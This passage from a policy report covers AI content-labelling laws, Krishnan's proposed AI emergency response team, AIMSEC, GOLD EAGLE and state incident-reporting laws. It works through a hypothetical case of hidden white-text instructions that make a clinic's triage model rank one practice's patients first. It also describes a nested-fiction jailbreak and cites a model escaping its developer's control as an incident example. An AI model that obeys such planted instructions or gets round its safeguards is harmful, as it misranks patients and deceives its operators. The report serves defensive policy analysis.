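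California has come closest to what Krishnan proposed. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers generators with more than a million monthly users and took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers must put a hidden label in every image, video and audio clip, give users the option of a visible one, and offer the public a free tool that detects whether their own system made or altered a file. State authorities can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The law doesn't cover text, which Krishnan also left out when he answered Cantwell.

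The law also addresses some of the gaps in Krishnan's plan. From January 2027, large platforms must check for provenance data and show it to users, and websites that host downloadable models may not knowingly offer any that lack the hidden label. From 2028, cameras and recorders must let users add provenance data to what they capture. According to Morgan Lewis, a provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the label must revoke the licence within 96 hours. These rules don't stop someone who already has a copy of an open model from using it to produce unlabelled content.

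The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* partly matches Gregory's position on privacy. It bars providers from retaining personal provenance data found in files that people submit to the detection tool. But Josh Becker, the state senator behind a bill to amend the act, promises in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that consumers will be able to find out where content came from "and, in many cases, who created it". Gregory had warned against disclosing who created content.

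Becker's bill, SB 1000, would extend the act to generators of any size and drop the option of a visible label. It would also replace the detection tool with one that verifies disclosures, a more accurate description of software that reads labels. The state Senate passed the bill 33 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000*, 2026), and it was still pending in early August.

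The European Union's rules are broader. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market. People and companies that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text on matters of public interest, must also disclose that they did so, though Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. In June, the European Commission introduced a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps (*Commission publishes Code of Practice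 on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

The EU thus requires text marking, which Krishnan told Cantwell still needed research. That research has since advanced, and in 2024 Google published a version of SynthID for text, releasing the code to other developers. But Google says the detector's confidence scores drop sharply when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text.

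## What is an AI emergency response team, and what has Krishnan done with NIST?

Krishnan's fourth recommendation was to create a team that would respond quickly to AI failures and newly discovered weaknesses. In his written statement, he argued that people would keep discovering such weaknesses even if Congress adopted all his transparency measures. He called the team an AI CERT, after the computer emergency response team of 1988, or ALRT (AI lead response team).

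### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It got in by guessing weak passwords and exploiting faults in common software, including a program that handled email. It usually skipped machines that already seemed to have a copy. But Morris feared that administrators would fake the presence of a copy to keep the worm out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. The copies piled up until machines were too slow to use. A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online.

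Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but they had trouble telling anyone, because many sites had cut themselves off from the network. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to set up a team that administrators could call in an emergency.

That team became the CERT Coordination Center, which is still at the institute. It can't order anyone to fix anything. If a researcher reports a flaw in a router, the center privately contacts the manufacturer, helps confirm the flaw and publishes a warning, normally 45 days after the first report. This is called coordinated disclosure. The center handles these cases on a web platform it built, which is described in its documentation, *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)*. Anyone can report a flaw there, with or without an account,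 according to the center's *VINCE* page. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the platform.

The institute is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a laboratory that the government pays an outside organisation to run for its long-term needs. Krishnan asked Congress to build the AI team "via existing FFRDCs", so his own university, Carnegie Mellon, stood to gain. His written statement does not mention this. Carnegie Mellon would have had competition, since the non-profit MITRE runs several such centres. Carnegie Mellon's long experience with software flaws is also a good reason to listen to its dean on the subject.

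### What the AI team would do

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, MITRE's ATLAS catalogues methods of attacking AI systems, and in August 2023 hackers at the DEF CON conference tested chatbots in public. Krishnan called these important steps but wanted a permanent institution. A database can record that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but it can't investigate the cause or bring the developer and its customers together to fix it.

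According to the statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's files, the AI emergency response team would connect the companies that sell AI, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it. It would record incidents, in which something has already gone wrong, and vulnerabilities, which someone could exploit later.

A clinic uses a program built on a commercial language model to read referral letters and rank patients by urgency. A nurse notices that the program ranks every patient from one private practice at the top. The practice's letters contain an instruction to the model, in white text on a white background, to put the patient first.

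1. The clinic reports the problem and the team records it. The team also finds an earlier report from an insurer whose claims software uses the same model.
2. The team analyses the two cases. The model has confused text it should summarise with instructions it should obey, so the fault lies partly in the model and not only in the clinic's program.
3. The team tests 200 letters containing the hidden line on a closed copy of the system. The trick works in 120 of them (60%). It also works on two other developers' models, though less often.
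4. The team recommends that software companies strip out invisible text before the model reads a letter, and that the developer train the model to ignore such instructions. After retraining, the trick works in 8 of the 200 letters (4%).
5. The team warns other companies that use the model, and later publishes its advice.

The first and last steps address what Krishnan called systemic risk. Many companies build on the same few models, so one flaw can appear in a clinic and an insurance office at once, and neither would know that the other had the same problem.

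He wanted the team to have deep technical knowledge of AI, understand the fields that use it and bring industry, government and universities together. It would also have to respond to urgent national security threats, such as AI helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and protect companies, civilian agencies and the armed forces, so it would need to combine open, restricted and classified work. An existing FFRDC may already have the secure buildings and cleared staff, which helps explain why Krishnan thought Congress could move "quickly" by using one. He also wanted to draw on NIST, whose expertise in measurement would be useful for the third step. But mixing civilian and military work could deter some of the companies the team needs, because a developer may hesitate to describe an unrepaired flaw to an organisation that also works for the military.

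### Where the comparison with software weakens

A programmer can often fix an ordinary software bug by changing a few lines, then run the attack again to confirm that it fails. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can simply find and delete the ones that make it follow instructions in white text. Retraining made the clinic's problem rarer but didn't remove it. If an attacker rewords the hidden line, the attack's success rate might return to 25%, and the retraining may have made the model worse at something else.

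This also makes it harder to publish weaknesses safely. A software warning is fairly safe once most users have installed the fix, but a detailed description of a model's weakness may stay useful to attackers for years. If the model is open, some people will keep running the old version even after a fix is released. Old software has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Some failures involve no attacker. For example, a hiring program that picks too few older applicants may be working as its developer intended. The team could record the complaint and measure the gap in selection rates, but it would need a standard set by someone else to call that gap a fault.

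The CERT Coordination Center has shown that its methods can still be useful. In April 2025 it published a note about two tricks that got past the safeguards of chatbots from several leading developers. In one, the user asked the chatbot to imagine a fictional scene, then a second scene inside it where the safety rules did not apply. No single patch would fix all the chatbots, but the center could alert the developers together and record their responses.

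### Who could order a repair?

Like the team it is modeled on, the AI team would only make recommendations. Krishnan addressed enforcement separately, in his written answer to Welch, who had co-sponsored a bill to create a federal commission for digital platforms. Krishnan wrote that existing agencies would govern AI in their own fields, while the proposed commission would supply expertise and coordinate with other governments.

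This arrangement uses what agencies already know. Officials who regulate medical products understand hospitals better than a new AI regulator would, and the commission could lend them specialists that each agency would struggle to hire on its own. The arrangement works less well when the fault is in a general-purpose model. A health regulator might be able to stop the clinic from using its program, and a state insurance commissioner could act against the insurer, but neither may have authority over the developer that supplied the model to both. A commission with expertise but no power over developers would not solve this problem, though the response team would at least show that the two cases had the same cause.

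### The National AI Advisory Committee

Krishnan also advised the government on these questions through NAIAC. Congress created the committee through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the president and the White House office that coordinates federal AI work. The commerce secretary appoints its members, and the first group of about two dozen took office in 2022. NIST gives the committee administrative support, such as organising its meetings. Neither NIST nor the president has to follow the committee's advice.

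Krishnan led the committee's AI Futures working group, which looked at longer-term opportunities and risks. The committee published findings on the potential future risks of AI in October 2023. The next month it published *Improve Monitoring of Emerging Risks from AI through Adverse Event Reporting*, which was closer to his proposal. Doctors use adverse event reporting to tell regulators about the side effects of medicines. A similar system for AI would do the recording that Krishnan wanted from his proposed team, and its data might reveal patterns, but it would not test models or arrange repairs.

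The committee was drafting advice for the incoming Trump administration in January 2025. The first members' three-year terms ran out that spring, and it is unclear how active the committee has been since.

### The research centre with NIST

AIMSEC, the centre Krishnan directs at Carnegie Mellon, does research and does not formally advise the government. It grew out of earlier work with NIST, including the workshop on the AI Risk Management Framework that he praised in his written statement. Carnegie Mellon announced a collaboration with NIST on AI risk on 30 August 2023, two weeks before the hearing. In September 2024, NIST awarded the university $6 million to establish the centre.

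AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* sets out three goals: to improve the science of evaluating AI and reducing its risks, to check evaluation methods with partners in industry and government, and to turn the results into software and training that other organisations can use. The second goal matters because a test that works in a university laboratory may be too slow or expensive for a hospital.

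AIMSEC's *Our Approach* describes four phases of an evaluation. For the clinic's program, system scoping would mean deciding what counts as "urgent" and which data the program needs. Model testing would use old letters that doctors had already ranked. Red teaming would bring in technical and medical experts to attack the program, and one of them might think of the white text. Field testing would then show how the program affected patients and staff, including whether nurses stopped checking its rankings. Krishnan had complained to Hickenlooper that people used "red teaming" too narrowly, and the centre treats it as only one phase of a longer process.

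The centre wants developers to begin this work while they can still change the design, and to keep the evidence they produce. A vendor that updates its model every month could then reuse its tests, which would partly answer Thierer's objection that audits go out of date.

In September 2026 AIMSEC introduced MARS, the Model-Agnostic Rigorous Sandbox, an open-source environment for testing AI systems. "Model-agnostic" means it does not depend on one developer's model, and outsiders can inspect its code. MARS is the kind of sandbox Krishnan asked for in 2023, but someone still has to set the score a system needs to pass.

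The centre also tries to improve AI systems. In August 2026 it described a method by Krishnan and his colleague Rema Padman that helps smaller models reach up to 86% of a large model's performance on clinical tasks. Small and rural hospitals could afford such models more easily, though the gap in performance may matter a great deal in a diagnosis.

AIMSEC works closely with the companies whose products it studies. It organised an October 2026 workshop with Microsoft Research on evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Zico Kolter, one of its faculty members, sat on OpenAI's board in 2025. These ties give researchers access to systems and expertise, but they would be a greater concern if the centre's methods became the official standard for those companies.

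### GOLD EAGLE and the October 2026 memo

AI has also become good at finding flaws in ordinary software, and the federal government has built a new system to handle them. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws found and help distribute repairs (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House (2026) launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE.

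The tool that CISA and the Treasury released in August handles the first steps of the process. It takes in reports, helps validate them and looks for duplicates, as Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. For example, if forty companies run similar AI tools on the same free code library, they may send in forty reports of one bug. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE.

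Participation in GOLD EAGLE is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the initiative mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix flaws. The brief adds that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day, although CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage it. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the system to help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

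Companies may also hesitate to take part. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, the former federal security official Shane Barney points out that they know little about what legal protection they would get, which matters most when a flaw has no fix yet. A 2015 law shields companies that share certain information about cyber threats, but in early September 2026 the law firm Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that it would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. Krishnan's AI team would depend on the same kind of trust, but his written statement proposes no legal protection for those who report.

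Like the team Krishnan proposed in 2023, GOLD EAGLE records, checks and shares vulnerabilities, but it deals with flaws that AI finds rather than flaws in AI itself. The clinic's nurse would have little use for it. Wiley Rein stresses that reporting a flaw to GOLD EAGLE is separate from reporting an active cybersecurity incident, so GOLD EAGLE does not cover the incident half of Krishnan's list.

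On 7 October 2026 Krishnan and his Carnegie Mellon colleagues Eric Heim and Vyas Sekar proposed an addition to this system in a policy memo, *A National Federated Agentic Cyber Range*. A cyber range is a closed network where people can attack software without harming anyone. According to AIMSEC's summary, they propose a national network of accredited sites that follow shared rules. The sites would test software safely, help organisations that can't afford testing and send verified findings to GOLD EAGLE and VINCE.

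The network would address a weakness in the clearinghouse, which is that AI tools can produce reports faster than people can check them. A software company will take a report more seriously if an accredited site has already reproduced the flaw. A small water utility could also get its software tested without building a laboratory. The memo keeps the testing and sharing from Krishnan's 2023 plan but spreads the testing across many sites. The network would also send more work to VINCE, which his own university operates.

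### Other response work in 2026

Congress never created the AI CERT, but by the end of 2023 the Software Engineering Institute had set up a similar group on its own, the AI Security Incident Response Team. The team analyses reported flaws in AI systems and works with the CERT Coordination Center to get them fixed and publicised, so it does most of the tasks on Krishnan's list. It focuses on security, though, so it probably wouldn't handle a biased hiring program if no attacker was involved.

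The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI security threats. The plan also told CISA to add AI to the instructions that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack on their own systems.

NIST has taken on more of the testing. After an executive order by President Biden in October 2023, it set up the AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department also made it industry's main contact for voluntary testing. The center covers the security threats Krishnan worried about better than it covers the everyday failures in hiring or health care.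 The June 2026 order assigned classified tests of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, and required them only to consult NIST's director.

In July 2026, NIST began a separate programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, which NIST keeps in a closed environment so that nobody can train on it. The first three tasks all involve image analysis. The programme is close to the independent testing Krishnan wanted, but developers with weak models can choose not to take part.

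Two states require reports of some AI incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, such as when a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also report these incidents, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

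New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both this law and California's provide for recording incidents, and California's summaries will share some of what the state learns. Neither law requires the state to reproduce a fault or recommend a repair. The clinic's flaw would probably not count as a critical safety incident in either state, even if a patient with an honest letter had waited longer because of it.
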